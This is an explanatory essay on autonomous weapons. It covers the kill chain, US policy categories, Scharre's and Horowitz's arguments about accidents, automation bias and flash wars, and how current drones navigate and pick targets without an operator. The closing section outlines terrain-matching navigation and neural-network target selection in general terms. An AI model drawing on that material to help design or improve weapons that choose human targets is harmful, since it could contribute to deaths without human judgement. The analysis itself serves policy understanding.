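# Automating the use of lethal force: what is technically feasible, and what Scharre (2018) and Horowitz (2019) argued

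## What it means to automate a decision to use lethal force

Automating the use of lethal force means handing software some or all of the decisions that lead up to an attack. Armed forces have long automated some of these decisions. In the Second World War, German submarines fired torpedoes that steered themselves towards the noise of a ship. The controversy is over weapons that pick their own targets, especially people, without anyone deciding on each attack. States have discussed such weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. They still have no agreed definition of these weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress.

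Two works shaped much of the argument. Paul Scharre wrote *Army of None* (2018), a book about autonomous weapons and how they fail, at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Scharre is a former US Army Ranger who served in Iraq and Afghanistan, and he led the Pentagon working group that drafted the first US policy on such weapons in 2012. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote the article *When Speed Kills* (2019), about how faster, less supervised weapons affect deterrence. He then served in the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, and explained the revised version of the same policy to reporters in Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role* (2023). Scharre and Horowitz had also co-written *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015), so some of the field's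 basic vocabulary comes from people who also hold positions in the dispute.

### One attack, step by step

US doctrine divides an attack on an unplanned target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. This means that someone finds a target, identifies it, tracks it, decides to attack, strikes, and looks at the result. Soldiers call the sequence the "kill chain", as The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, a summary of the doctrine, explains. The sequence goes back to a 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, then head of the US Air Force, who predicted that it would become possible to find, fix or track, and target anything moving on the Earth's surface. "Engage" and "assess" were added later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000).

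Suppose a small unit is watching a valley, with an armed drone overhead, and four people walk out of a tree line.

To find the four people, a soldier with binoculars or the person at the drone's camera has to notice movement, usually after choosing to watch that tree line because of a report or a hunch. The observer then has to identify them as the squad that shelled a village yesterday or as farmers, using knowledge that is not in the picture, such as what people in this valley normally carry or whether a friendly patrol is overdue. In the doctrine, this identification belongs to the "fix" step, at least on Italy's reading, which NATO (2016) printed among the national reservations to its targeting manual.

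Tracking means following the same four people over time. If they pass behind a house and three come out, the observer has to remember that there was a fourth. Machines have long done much of this work. Scharre explained in *Killer Robots and Autonomous Weapons With Paul Scharre*, a Council on Foreign Relations interview about his book, that automation already does all the tracking and aiming on warships.

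A commander deciding whether to use lethal force has to judge whether the rules allow an attack on the people targeted, whether the attack is worth making, which weapon to use, and whether to wait until the targets are clear of a house. A human can also refuse to attack. Soldiers sometimes refuse when their government orders them to fire on their own citizens, and Scharre pointed out in the Future of Life Institute's *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre* (2020) that autonomous weapons could remove that check on a dictator.

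In the strike itself, a person traditionally aimed and fired. With a weapon steered by remote control, they could still turn it away in the last seconds if a child ran into view. Terminal guidance is software that steers a weapon through the last stretch to a target an operator has already picked, and it sometimes removes the chance to turn the weapon away. The last step is assessment, when someone looks at who was hit and finds out that the four were farmers. They also check whether the survivors are wounded or surrendering, and decide whether to fire again.

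A machine "decides" only in the sense that its software compares sensor data with criteria, either written by people or derived by a program from examples, and acts when the match is good enough. In the same interview with the Future of Life Institute, Scharre used a thermostat as the simplest case and described autonomy as the freedom to perform some task in some environment for some period of time. A weapon can therefore have a great deal of autonomy in flying and none in choosing whom to attack.

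Scharre and Sayler (2016) stressed that humans would still program and launch even a fully autonomous weapon, which would then select its own targets over a wide area. The human decision comes earlier and is more general. In the valley, the commander would approve attacks on anything that fits a certain description, within certain boundaries, for the next hour, rather than an attack on these four people. The commander would give that approval before anyone had walked out of the trees.

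### Three categories of weapon

Scharre reported that participants in the first CCW talks, in May 2014, had a serious discussion but seemed confused about what they were discussing. Much of the debate has since used terms from the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Its categories depend mainly on what the operator does and much less on how sophisticated the weapon is.

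A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may, by itself, search for potential targets, track and prioritize them, time the shot and home in on the target. The standard example is a "fire and forget" missile. The pilot selects an enemy aircraft, launches the missile and turns away, and the missile's seeker guides it to the target.

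A supervised autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets itself while a human watches. The directive calls such weapons "operator-supervised" and defines them as designed to give operators "the ability to intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable. Aegis, the combat system that connects the radars and weapons of US Navy destroyers, works this way in its automatic mode. This mode is for attacks by many fast missiles at once, when a crew could not approve each shot in time. Scharre told the Council on Foreign Relations that at least 30 countries have defences with such a mode.

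The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". This definition covers both supervised weapons and fully autonomous ones, in which nobody can intervene after launch. An early example is the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition (an expendable armed drone that circles an area until it finds a target). From the early 1990s, it could detect enemy radars by their emissions and destroy them. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, summer 2026) classes it as "arguably" autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. A modern drone with far better software counts as semi-autonomous if a soldier has to choose each target.

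Many writers express the same distinctions as a human "in the loop" (semi-autonomous), "on the loop" (supervised) or "out of the loop" (fully autonomous).

The 2012 directive referred to a "human operator", and Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the revision drops "human". The change has little effect because the glossary defines an operator as a person. The wording may well change again, since the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon in June to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. These terms now have financial and contractual consequences too. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* recounts that earlier in 2026 the Pentagon took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop contractual safeguards against the use of its models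 in fully autonomous weapons.

The same weapon can belong to different categories depending on how it is operated. Aegis is the clearest example, because in peacetime its crew normally makes the firing decisions and the automatic mode stays off. According to Just Security, the Altius drone, made by the US company Anduril, can also carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop". But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on every target, which makes the drone semi-autonomous in practice. The directive allows for this, and treats a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as autonomous when determining who must approve it.

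Even a homing missile's classification depends on how crews use it. It counts as semi-autonomous because they follow procedures meant to ensure that only the targets they chose are in the seeker's view when it switches on. If a crew fires the same missile towards a stretch of sea where an enemy ship might turn up, it is hard to say that anyone selected the ship it hits.

The phrase "specific target group" is similarly ambiguous. The directive's examples are a particular flight of aircraft or formation of tanks, and it excludes a general class such as one model of tank. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for single tanks nearby, the directive does not settle whether a human has still selected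 those targets. The swarm may have moved from one category to another in mid-flight, with no change to its software.

US policy does not forbid any of the three categories, although news reports often claim that it does. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and most autonomous weapons need additional approval from senior officials. Requiring human judgment is looser than requiring human control. According to a separate Congressional Research Service (2026) note on the Anthropic dispute, a human must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously.

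### Three meanings of "technically feasible"

Whether machines can do all this is a question with at least three different answers, because people use "feasible" for different things.

In the least demanding sense, automating the decision means that a machine can carry out every step, from search to strike, without human help. A single successful attack is enough to prove this. The Harpy met this standard for radars decades ago. CNAS made the claim for targets in general when it announced Scharre's book in 2018, saying that the technology to build weapons that attack without human input already existed.

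A military buyer wants to know how often the weapon will make mistakes and whether that rate is tolerable. The weapon can attack something it should have left alone or fail to attack something it should have. Making the software more cautious generally reduces the first kind of error and increases the second. The Department of Defense openly accepts this trade-off. In its directive, it asks for the risk of unintended attacks to be reduced to "acceptable levels", and adds that this does not mean getting the risk as low as possible by never attacking.

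The error rate under wartime conditions also has to be known in advance, which is difficult because the enemy will try to make the system fail. A recognition program may perform very well on a test range but badly a month later, once the other side has deployed decoys, jammed the radio link or changed how its vehicles look. For this reason, the directive requires testing against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Few civilian products have to meet such a requirement.

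The most demanding meaning concerns the law of war, also called international humanitarian law. It applies to every weapon, and states at the CCW agree that this includes autonomous ones. Three of its rules matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to target only fighters and military objects, not civilians. Civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and attackers may not target fighters who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight on (*hors de combat*, "out of combat"). Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker expects. Precautions are the steps an attacker must take to spare civilians, such as checking that the target is what it seems, choosing a less harmful weapon or moment when possible, and calling off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

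Some of this looks like recognition, which software might learn. Judging proportionality does not, because it requires comparing expected civilian harm with expected military advantage, and the two have no common unit. The military advantage of destroying a target also depends on the commander's plan for the whole battle. A Harpy can recognise the signal of a military radar, but the signal carries no information about whether there is a clinic next door.

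The more a commander can decide beforehand, the less of this judging the machine must do. A captain who switches on a ship's automatic defences during a missile attack has already decided nearly everything, because an incoming missile is a military object and will remain one. It is much harder to decide in advance whether a person will be a lawful target, because that can depend on what the person is doing at the time. Someone who drops their rifle and surrenders is no longer a lawful target, and a commander can't know an hour ahead who will do this.

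People also disagree about whether performance is the right test. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Scharre described one camp as holding that the law regulates results on the battlefield, so a machine that spared more civilians than human soldiers do ought to be used. Others hold that a human should weigh the value of a life before taking it, even an enemy soldier's, and they would object however low the machine's error rate was.

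People who disagree about feasibility are therefore often answering different questions. Horowitz (2016) wrote that simple autonomous weapons were already possible, but that robots able to distinguish a person holding a rifle from a person holding a stick seemed to be still "on the horizon". Both statements can be true, since a machine may complete an attack without being good at identifying the people it attacks. Software that could distinguish rifles from sticks would still have to determine whether the person with the rifle was a soldier or a shepherd guarding a flock.

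## Scharre's argument in Army of None (2018)

Much of *Army of None* is reporting. Scharre visits a drone-swarm experiment in California, a high-school robotics lab and the centre where the US Navy trains its Aegis crews, and the argument comes out in pieces along the way. Put in order, it runs roughly like this:

1. Machines can already find and attack some kinds of target with no human input, and such machines are getting easier to build.
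2. A machine follows its programming even where a person would see that the rule does not fit the situation.
3. Any complex weapon will sometimes fail in ways that its designers and testers did not foresee.
4. If nobody can stop a weapon after launch, one failure can go on doing damage until the weapon runs out of fuel, ammunition or targets.
5. Armed forces will feel pressure to automate anyway, because speed wins battles, and the automated forces of two rivals may set each other off.

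Scharre concluded that armed forces should automate the tasks machines do better but keep a person able to stop the weapon, and that governments should consider limits narrower than a total ban. The evidence is much stronger for the claims about accidents than for the claim about speed.

### Simple weapons and hard judgements

Scharre based his feasibility claim on weapons that armed forces had already bought. About thirty countries have supervised defences, which generally fire at missiles and aircraft rather than people. Scharre treated Israel's Harpy as one of the few weapons to go further. He compared it with HARM, an American missile that also homes in on radars. HARM flies for about four and a half minutes, so a pilot has to know of a particular radar before firing. A Harpy can stay up for two and a half hours and cover up to 500 kilometres, so whoever launches it only needs to suspect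 that there are radars in the area.

The Harpy had a forerunner in a version of the Tomahawk missile that the US Navy deployed in the 1980s. It flew a search pattern over the sea and attacked any Soviet ship whose radar it detected. The Navy never fired it in combat and withdrew it in the early 1990s. In a talk at the Carnegie Council in May 2018, Scharre passed on an explanation he had heard from Navy people. Such missiles are expensive, a ship carries only a few, and a captain who doesn't know where the enemy is has little reason to fire one. A drone that can return when it finds nothing removes that objection. So technical feasibility had little to do with why these weapons had stayed rare.

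Scharre concluded that individuals as well as states now had the technology to build lethal autonomous weapons after visiting his local high school, where students were finishing in nine weeks a robot project that had taken two years not long before. This is a large inference, since the students were building a tour guide and an internet-connected coffee machine. But he claimed only that crude weapons were within reach, and a crude weapon doesn't need to judge whom it hits.

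Scharre uses two stories to argue that judgement in context is much harder. In the spring of 2004, he was in a sniper team watching for Taliban fighters from a mountain near Afghanistan's border with Pakistan. A farmer spotted them, and soon afterwards a girl of five or six came up from the village with two goats and walked a long, slow loop around the team, glancing at them. The soldiers heard chirping that they took for whistling at the goats, and only later realised that it was a radio and that she was reporting their position. Taliban fighters arrived soon after she left, and the team had to pull out after a firefight. When the soldiers talked it over, nobody raised the idea of shooting her.

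Scharre read the law of war as permitting them to shoot the girl, because it sets no minimum age for a combatant and someone who spots for the enemy is taking part in the fighting. He argued that a machine programmed to kill lawful targets would have attacked her, and that this would have been wrong.

The machine in this story has to be very good, because it must work out that a child herding goats is an enemy scout from clues that the soldiers themselves partly misread. So even a weapon that perceived everything correctly and never broke the law could do something that every soldier present would have refused to do. An engineer could add a rule against attacking children, but that only helps with a case somebody has already thought of.

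The other story is about facts more than morals. On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker outside Moscow when the Soviet satellite warning system reported an American missile launch, and then four more, at its highest level of confidence. Tension was high because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people. Petrov knew that the system was new and might have bugs. He also thought a real surprise attack would involve far more than five missiles. He telephoned the ground radar operators, who saw nothing. He still put the odds of a real attack at about even, but he correctly reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm.

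Scharre wrote that a machine in Petrov's place would have done whatever its programmers had told it to do. But some of what Petrov did is easy to program. Engineers can design a system to check satellite warnings against a separate radar, and Scharre conceded later in the book that a warning system with some information about American nuclear doctrine might have classified the attack as false. A general suspicion that the equipment might be wrong is harder to program. Petrov's is also a single case, and it is famous because he was right.

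### Accidents that testing cannot rule out

Scharre doubted that foreseeing more situations and writing better rules would ever be enough to prevent accidents. He drew on the normal accident theory of Charles Perrow, a sociologist who argued that complexity and tight coupling together make accidents inevitable over a long enough time. Complexity means that the parts of a system can affect one another in more ways than anyone can list or test. Tight coupling means that trouble in one part spreads to the others at once, leaving people no time to notice and improvise.

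The textbook case is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Moisture from a leaky seal shut off the pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown it. Then a relief valve stuck open, and its indicator failed. The first failures happened within 13 seconds. The operators could have managed each fault alone, but they needed eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours to discover the open one.

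Scharre saw the same pattern in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, where the US Army used Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. One battery had old equipment that could not connect to the rest of its battalion. In late March, its computer classified a descending aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The aircraft was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait. Its friend-or-foe signal was not working, and the battery could not have read it anyway, because nobody had loaded the codes. A 22-year-old lieutenant who had just finished training had to decide whether to fire. She radioed other units to ask whether they saw a missile. They did not, but their radars might not have been in a position to see one. With seconds left to decide, the crew fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

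The next day an American F-16 fired on another Patriot battery and knocked out its radar, without hurting anyone. The Army then ordered crews to approve every shot at a radar-hunting missile, and to keep launchers on standby so that firing at one took two deliberate steps. Batteries could still fire automatically at ballistic missiles, which give less warning. On 2 April a battery on the way to Baghdad detected what looked like a ballistic missile but was a false track, probably created by interference between Patriot radars. When the commander ordered the launchers off standby, two missiles launched immediately, because the new approval rule did not cover ballistic missiles and the battery was still on automatic for them. The missiles flew toward the false target and hit a US Navy F/A-18 nearby, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

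The Patriot's error rate depends on what one counts. Army investigators called the friendly-fire rate unacceptable because it was three of twelve engagements, or 25 per cent. In one of those three, however, a friendly aircraft attacked a Patriot battery. Patriot crews shot down nine Iraqi missiles and two friendly aircraft, so about 18 per cent of their kills were mistakes. But more than sixty batteries were operating while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, which Scharre reckoned gave millions of chances for a mistake. By that count the error rate looks excellent, although the two mistakes killed three people.

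Army researchers blamed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, and investigators described a culture of "trusting the system without question". Scharre agreed, and wrote that the crews did not question the machine when they should have. This is hard to reconcile with his own account of the Tornado, in which the lieutenant checked with others and had no information suggesting that the aircraft was friendly. A person can act as a check on a machine only if they have information the machine lacks, as Petrov did and the lieutenant did not.

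A rival school of researchers holds that some organisations can run complex and dangerous systems with very few accidents. These "high-reliability organisations" have highly trained people who expect failure and learn from near misses. One example is the US Navy's submarine safety programme. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. After losing the *Thresher* in 1963, it began checking every safety-critical part repeatedly throughout each submarine's life, and by 2003 it had lost no submarine certified under the programme.

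Scharre used the Navy's Aegis ships to examine whether a weapon could reach that standard. Officers begin writing the rules for automatic fire months before a deployment, based on the threats in a particular region, and the captain approves them. When the ship arrives, the crew runs the rules with the weapons physically disabled by a key, to see whether any local traffic would trigger them. Only the captain can activate the rules or delegate that power in writing. Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the training centre, had a crew demonstrate the automatic mode on a simulator. The officer in charge turned the key to let the system fire and turned it back as soon as the missile launched.

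Patriot crews in 2003 had a handful of modes, whose rules other people had written years earlier. Scharre thought Patriot's automation largely replaced the crew's decisions, while Aegis's automation carried out decisions the captain had already made.

The worst mistake with Aegis was a human error. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, during a gun battle with Iranian boats, mistook an airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. The airliner was flying a normal commercial route and broadcasting its identity, and Scharre thought that a system following well-written automatic rules would not have fired. He counted no similar incident in the nearly thirty years that followed. But crews normally leave the automatic mode off in peacetime, and Scharre told the 80,000 Hours podcast around late 2025 that such modes had seen little use in conflicts. The good record is therefore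 stronger evidence that the Navy uses the mode sparingly than that the mode is safe.

Scharre's conclusion was closer to Perrow's. He relied on the political scientist Scott Sagan, who had expected the optimists to be right about the safety of American nuclear weapons but changed his mind after finding a long series of close calls. He also thought that fully autonomous weapons would lack what makes organisations like the Aegis crews reliable. These crews use their equipment every day, whereas wars are rare and unlike training. Autonomous weapons would also face an enemy looking for faults to exploit, which reactor operators do not, and researchers had already fooled the image-recognition software of the time with pictures no human would misread. Most importantly, people make such organisations reliable, and a fully autonomous weapon has no people with it after launch.

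Few armed forces could copy the Navy. John Hawley, the engineering psychologist who led the Army's three-year review of the Patriot accidents, told Scharre that the Army was "too sloppy an organization" for the rigour these systems require.

### How much damage before someone can stop it

Scharre wrote that where a machine does a task better than a human, the machine should do it, but that this is no reason to remove the person who could stop it. Airliners, for example, fly on autopilot with pilots in the cockpit. People who favour autonomous weapons often argue that humans make mistakes too, so armed forces should use whichever makes fewer, an argument Scharre called a red herring. He wanted armed forces to ask how much damage a weapon could do between going wrong and the next moment when a human could intervene, and whether they could accept that damage.

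Scharre compares a runaway autonomous weapon to a runaway gun, a faulty machine gun that keeps firing after the gunner lets go of the trigger. The autonomous weapon would be worse because it would also aim. Armed forces buy weapons in quantity, too, and every copy would have the same flaw and make the same mistake in the same situation, whereas a different officer in the lieutenant's seat might have judged the Tornado differently. John Borrie, of the UN's disarmament research institute, warned Scharre of "incidents of mass lethality".

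A made-up example shows how an average can hide this. Suppose crews approve 10,000 strikes one by one and get one in a hundred wrong. They make about 100 wrong strikes, spread over a whole war, with time to learn from each. Now suppose a fleet of fully autonomous weapons carries out the same 10,000 strikes, with a 99 per cent chance of making no mistakes and a 1 per cent chance that a shared flaw sends every strike to the wrong target. The expected number of wrong strikes is again 100 (1% × 10,000), but in the bad case all 10,000 could happen before anyone understands what is happening.

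Which of these is worse depends on what one is worried about. Over many wars, both would kill the same number of civilians on average, and a machine with a lower average would save lives. But one catastrophic night is far more likely to start or widen a war than 100 scattered errors. In practice, nobody would know that the chance of catastrophe was 1 per cent. The strongest part of Scharre's case seems to be that when testing can't reveal the odds of a disaster, limiting its size is the safer course.

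The same reasoning allows for some fully autonomous weapons. According to Scharre, the possible damage depends on range, endurance, sensors and ammunition as well as on supervision. A weapon that nobody can recall can do little harm if it carries one warhead and searches a small patch of open sea for twenty minutes, while a supervised weapon with a full magazine and an inattentive crew might do a lot.

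### Flash crashes and flash wars

Scharre also feared that the automated forces of two rivals could react to each other and escalate before humans could step in. He called this a flash war, after the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010.

That afternoon an investment company set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. To avoid swamping the market, the program sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, but it ignored price and time. High-frequency traders, whose software trades in millionths of a second, bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second stretch the traders' programs exchanged 27,000 contracts. The falling prices pulled other markets down, and within minutes the Dow Jones index had lost nearly 10 per cent. Then an automatic safeguard at the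 exchange halted trading in the contracts for five seconds, and the markets recovered.

Two programs are enough to produce this kind of spiral, as happened when two booksellers on Amazon let software set their prices for the same biology book. Once a day the first seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the second's, and a few hours later the second's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Neither rule would have caused trouble against an ordinary competitor, but together they multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268 each round, a rise of about 27 per cent a day. The book reached $23,698,655.93 before somebody noticed.

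Stock markets have had circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices fall too fast, since the crash of 1987. In 2012 regulators added breakers for individual stocks. Trading in a stock stops for five minutes if its price spends more than 15 seconds outside a band around its average over the last five minutes. A handful trip on an average day, and more than 1,200 did on one day in August 2015. They keep initial errors from turning into disasters, though they don't prevent the errors themselves.

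Wars have no exchange that could do this and, as Scharre put it at the Carnegie Council, no referee to call a time-out. Rivals will not show each other their software, so neither can test beforehand how their machines will interact. *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018) makes the same comparison and warns that accidents could make conflicts spiral out of control. An attack on a ship also cannot be undone, unlike the tens of thousands of absurd trades that regulators cancelled after the flash crash.

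Scharre pointed to the East China Sea as a place where automated weapons might start a conflict. In 2013 China flew a drone over islands that both it and Japan claim. Japan announced that it would shoot down drones entering its territory, and China replied that it would treat this as an act of war. Humans were making all the decisions then. If both sides used automated patrols authorized to fire in self-defence, the first exchange of fire might be over before either government knew about it.

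Army of None includes one of the best objections to the idea, from Bradford Tousley, who ran an office at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Tousley told Scharre that the stock-market analogy was a great one, but he wasn't worried about a flash war because missiles and ships take time to travel. Even a hypersonic weapon might take 20 minutes to cover 700 miles. He thought things could go wrong in milliseconds only in cyberspace and electronic warfare. Scharre contrasted this with the view of Heather Roff, a researcher at Arizona State University, who worried less about single weapons than about linked ones, because a clash between two patrols could quickly draw in everything connected to them.

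Scharre then gave up much of this claim at the Carnegie Council, where he said that a flash war between physical weapons was probably not that plausible because events would move slowly enough for humans to begin to react. He was more worried about cyberspace. His Foreign Policy essay, four months later, opened with drones, missiles and cyberweapons together, without this qualification. Tousley was surely right about the milliseconds, but 20 minutes is still not long for a government to find out whether its own drone fired first.

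### Human-machine teams and the question of a ban

Scharre still accepted a role for machines in combat. One chapter of the book is about "centaur warfighters", teams of humans and machines. The idea comes up earlier in the book, when William Kennedy, a former nuclear submariner and reactor-safety specialist, tells Scharre that automation may be more reliable than people in emergencies that designers have foreseen, but that people are needed for the others. The Economist's review of the book, *Once were warriors*, gives the example of a squadron of drones directed from a crewed aircraft, in which the drones may add precision and quick analysis. Lawrence Freedman, a historian of strategy, praised Scharre in a *Book Review* (2018) for Foreign Affairs for getting past the clichés about "killer robots".

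Scharre was more doubtful about a total ban. Early twentieth-century attempts to ban submarines and aircraft failed, he pointed out, and the ban on chemical weapons did not stop Bashar al-Assad's Syria from using them. If only scrupulous governments obeyed a ban on autonomous weapons, the worst governments would be the ones left with the weapons. Robert Work, then the Pentagon's second-in-command, also worried about how the United States should respond if competitors let machines decide and the machines proved faster, even if their decisions were bad.

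A narrower option would forbid only machines that target people. Scharre laid out the case for it at the Carnegie Council and said that it was in the book, but that he was not endorsing it. The case rests largely on surrender. If a weapon were programmed to spare anyone who raises their arms and waves a white cloth, enemy soldiers would have to know the signal, and they could then wave the cloth and keep advancing. A human can often see through such a trick, but Scharre thought one could argue that the problem was too hard for machines. It arises much less often when the targets are tanks and radars.

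### What he has changed since 2018

The book has a chapter subtitled "An Arms Race in Speed", but Scharre later argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that there was no AI arms race in the usual scholarly sense. He used a definition in which military spending grows by more than 10 per cent a year, compared with a normal 4 or 5 per cent, because rivals are reacting to each other. One estimate put the Pentagon's spending on AI research and development in 2020 at $5 billion, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. Even doubling that amount would have raised the whole budget by less than 1 per cent, though the estimate doesn't show how fast AI spending was growing.

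He kept the underlying worry and described it as a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to feel safer make others less safe, so they respond in kind. If one side automates to react faster, the other has to follow, and both may end up with less control over their wars and no lasting advantage. He also warned, at more length than in the book, that fear of falling behind leads armed forces to skimp on testing. His example, which did not involve AI, was the V-22 Osprey, a tiltrotor aircraft. Under schedule pressure, its developers carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic effect that later caused a crash, killing 19 people.

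By the time of the 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre's forecasts had become quite cautious. He expected isolated uses of autonomous weapons within five to ten years, wider use after 15 to 20, and war too fast for humans to manage only after perhaps 30 or 40. He expected war to reach that speed much sooner in cyberspace, but said an exchange of missiles would still take hours. He also conceded that history offers no real example of an accidental war, although he had coined the term "flash war". The slow timetable rests on how long armed forces take to change the way they fight. His record on the technology itself would suggest a faster one, since he acknowledged that things he had expected around 2040 were already happening.

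Scharre also slightly qualified his argument about Petrov in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, suggested that current language models have learned enough about nuclear strategy to flag a five-missile attack as suspicious. Scharre agreed that they might, but questioned how reliably, since nobody has data on real surprise attacks to train or test them on. He preferred a smaller role for such a model, making the case that an alarm is false so that the officers on duty would know what to check.

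Scharre had become more definite about limits by the time he spoke to 80,000 Hours. He said that a total ban was unrealistic because no major military power supported one, but that a ban on autonomous weapons that target people was worth exploring. He argued that a crew can climb out of a targeted tank and run, but people have no such escape from a weapon that targets people. He granted that there is a military case for these weapons in Ukraine, where jamming cuts the link between operators and the drones they use to hunt individual soldiers.

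He also proposed an agreement on how autonomous ships and aircraft should behave near a rival's in peacetime, modelled on the US-Soviet agreement to prevent incidents at sea. He wanted armed forces to build "human circuit breakers" into their own systems, so that an autonomous weapon could do only a limited amount before a person had to act for it to continue. A stock exchange can impose circuit breakers on every trader at once, but each armed force would have to adopt its own without being able to see whether its rivals had done the same.

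## How a weapon finds and recognises a target without an operator

A human can act as a circuit breaker only while they can still communicate with the weapon. At the front in Ukraine, jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and a drone that depends on the pilot then usually crashes. One response is to have onboard software do the pilot's work. The software has to get the drone to the right area, detect the objects there, choose one and steer into it. Engineers had automated each of these steps in some form before 2018, mostly on expensive missiles built for a few easily recognised kinds of target. Since then the technology has become much cheaper, and camera-based systems can recognise many more kinds of object.

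### Navigating without satellites

A drone that loses satellite signals can still estimate its position from its own motion sensors, but small errors add up, so it needs an outside reference, such as the terrain below, to correct them. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian Geran-4 and Geran-5 gain terrain-matching navigation* (2026) describes the Russian method. Before launch, the crew stores pictures of the terrain along the route in the drone's computer. In flight, software compares them with the camera's view, works out the drone's position and corrects its course.

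Since the 1970s, American cruise missiles have navigated by comparing the height of the ground below with a stored map, a method called terrain contour matching. Robotics Press' *A Strike Drone That Can Fly Blind—and Still Hit Its Target* puts the price of a Tomahawk missile at $1.5 million, and argues that the new development is navigation without satellites on drones costing less than $1,000. So in 2018 a rich state could already guide weapons without satellites, and by 2026 both sides in Ukraine were doing it cheaply. Russia used image matching on its small Molniya, V2U and Lancet drones before adding it to the larger Geran-4 and Geran-5, which it sends against targets deep inside Ukraine. Ukrainian companies have their own versions, according to the KSE Institute's *Harnessing Ukraine's Drone Innovations to Advance* (2025).

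Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises Ukraine's president on defence technology, told Ukrainians that electronic warfare does not affect a drone flying this way. Jamming does not, because the drone does not navigate by a signal, but its camera still needs a view of ground that resembles the stored pictures, which is harder to get in fog or darkness. Stanovych (2026), in *Russia's newer Geran attack drones already carry cameras that read the ground*, reports a presidential adviser's warning that Ukraine may have to turn off its road lights if such drones attack in large numbers at night. Russia is studying navigation by the Earth's magnetic field, which would not need a view of the ground.

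### Detecting objects and choosing among them

A Harpy finds a radar by detecting its transmissions. A parked lorry emits no such signal, so software has to recognise it in an image. Developers use a neural network for this, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers rather than hand-written rules. They collect images in which people have marked the objects, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers until the program's output matches the marks. Given a new image, the network draws a box around each object it detects and attaches a label and a score. The weapon's software ignores boxes that score below a limit the developers have set.

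The network's score reflects how closely an object resembles the training examples, not how likely it is to be a lawful target. If those examples included no school buses, the network may label a school bus as whichever military vehicle it most resembles.

Neural networks could already find cars and people in ordinary photographs in 2018, but it was hard to do this aboard a small drone, quickly enough to steer by, over a battlefield where vehicles are hidden. Networks have improved since then. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), a Washington research group, explained that a network trained for one narrow and predictable job, such as recognising certain images, needs little processing power or memory. The small computers found in Russian drones cost only a few hundred dollars, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation.

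The war has also supplied a great deal of footage of real targets, which developers of such networks want. The makers of the Lancet appear to have retrained its networks on larger and better collections of images, according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. This study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, drew on Russian Telegram channels and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers.

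When the network detects several objects, the weapon ranks them using a rule that people wrote before launch. The rule might rank a tank above a lorry, for instance, and exclude anything beyond a boundary. Because the rule relies on the network's labels, a labelling mistake carries through to the attack.

One of the newest Molniya drones killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. According to Meduza, investigators believe that an operator sends these drones towards a particular place, such as a petrol station, and that on the approach the software picks out an object it has learned to recognise, such as a propane tank. Because a person chooses the place, the design leaves less to the machine than "fully autonomous" suggests.

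The V2U appears to rely less on an operator. Versions that Ukraine recovered in the summer of 2025 still had a modem, so an operator could have had some contact with them, but those recovered that autumn had none. CSIS inferred from wreckage and the drones' behaviour that the software searches for and selects targets by itself. CSIS was less sure how V2Us fly in groups of six or seven, but suggested that each may recognise the others by markings painted on their wings.

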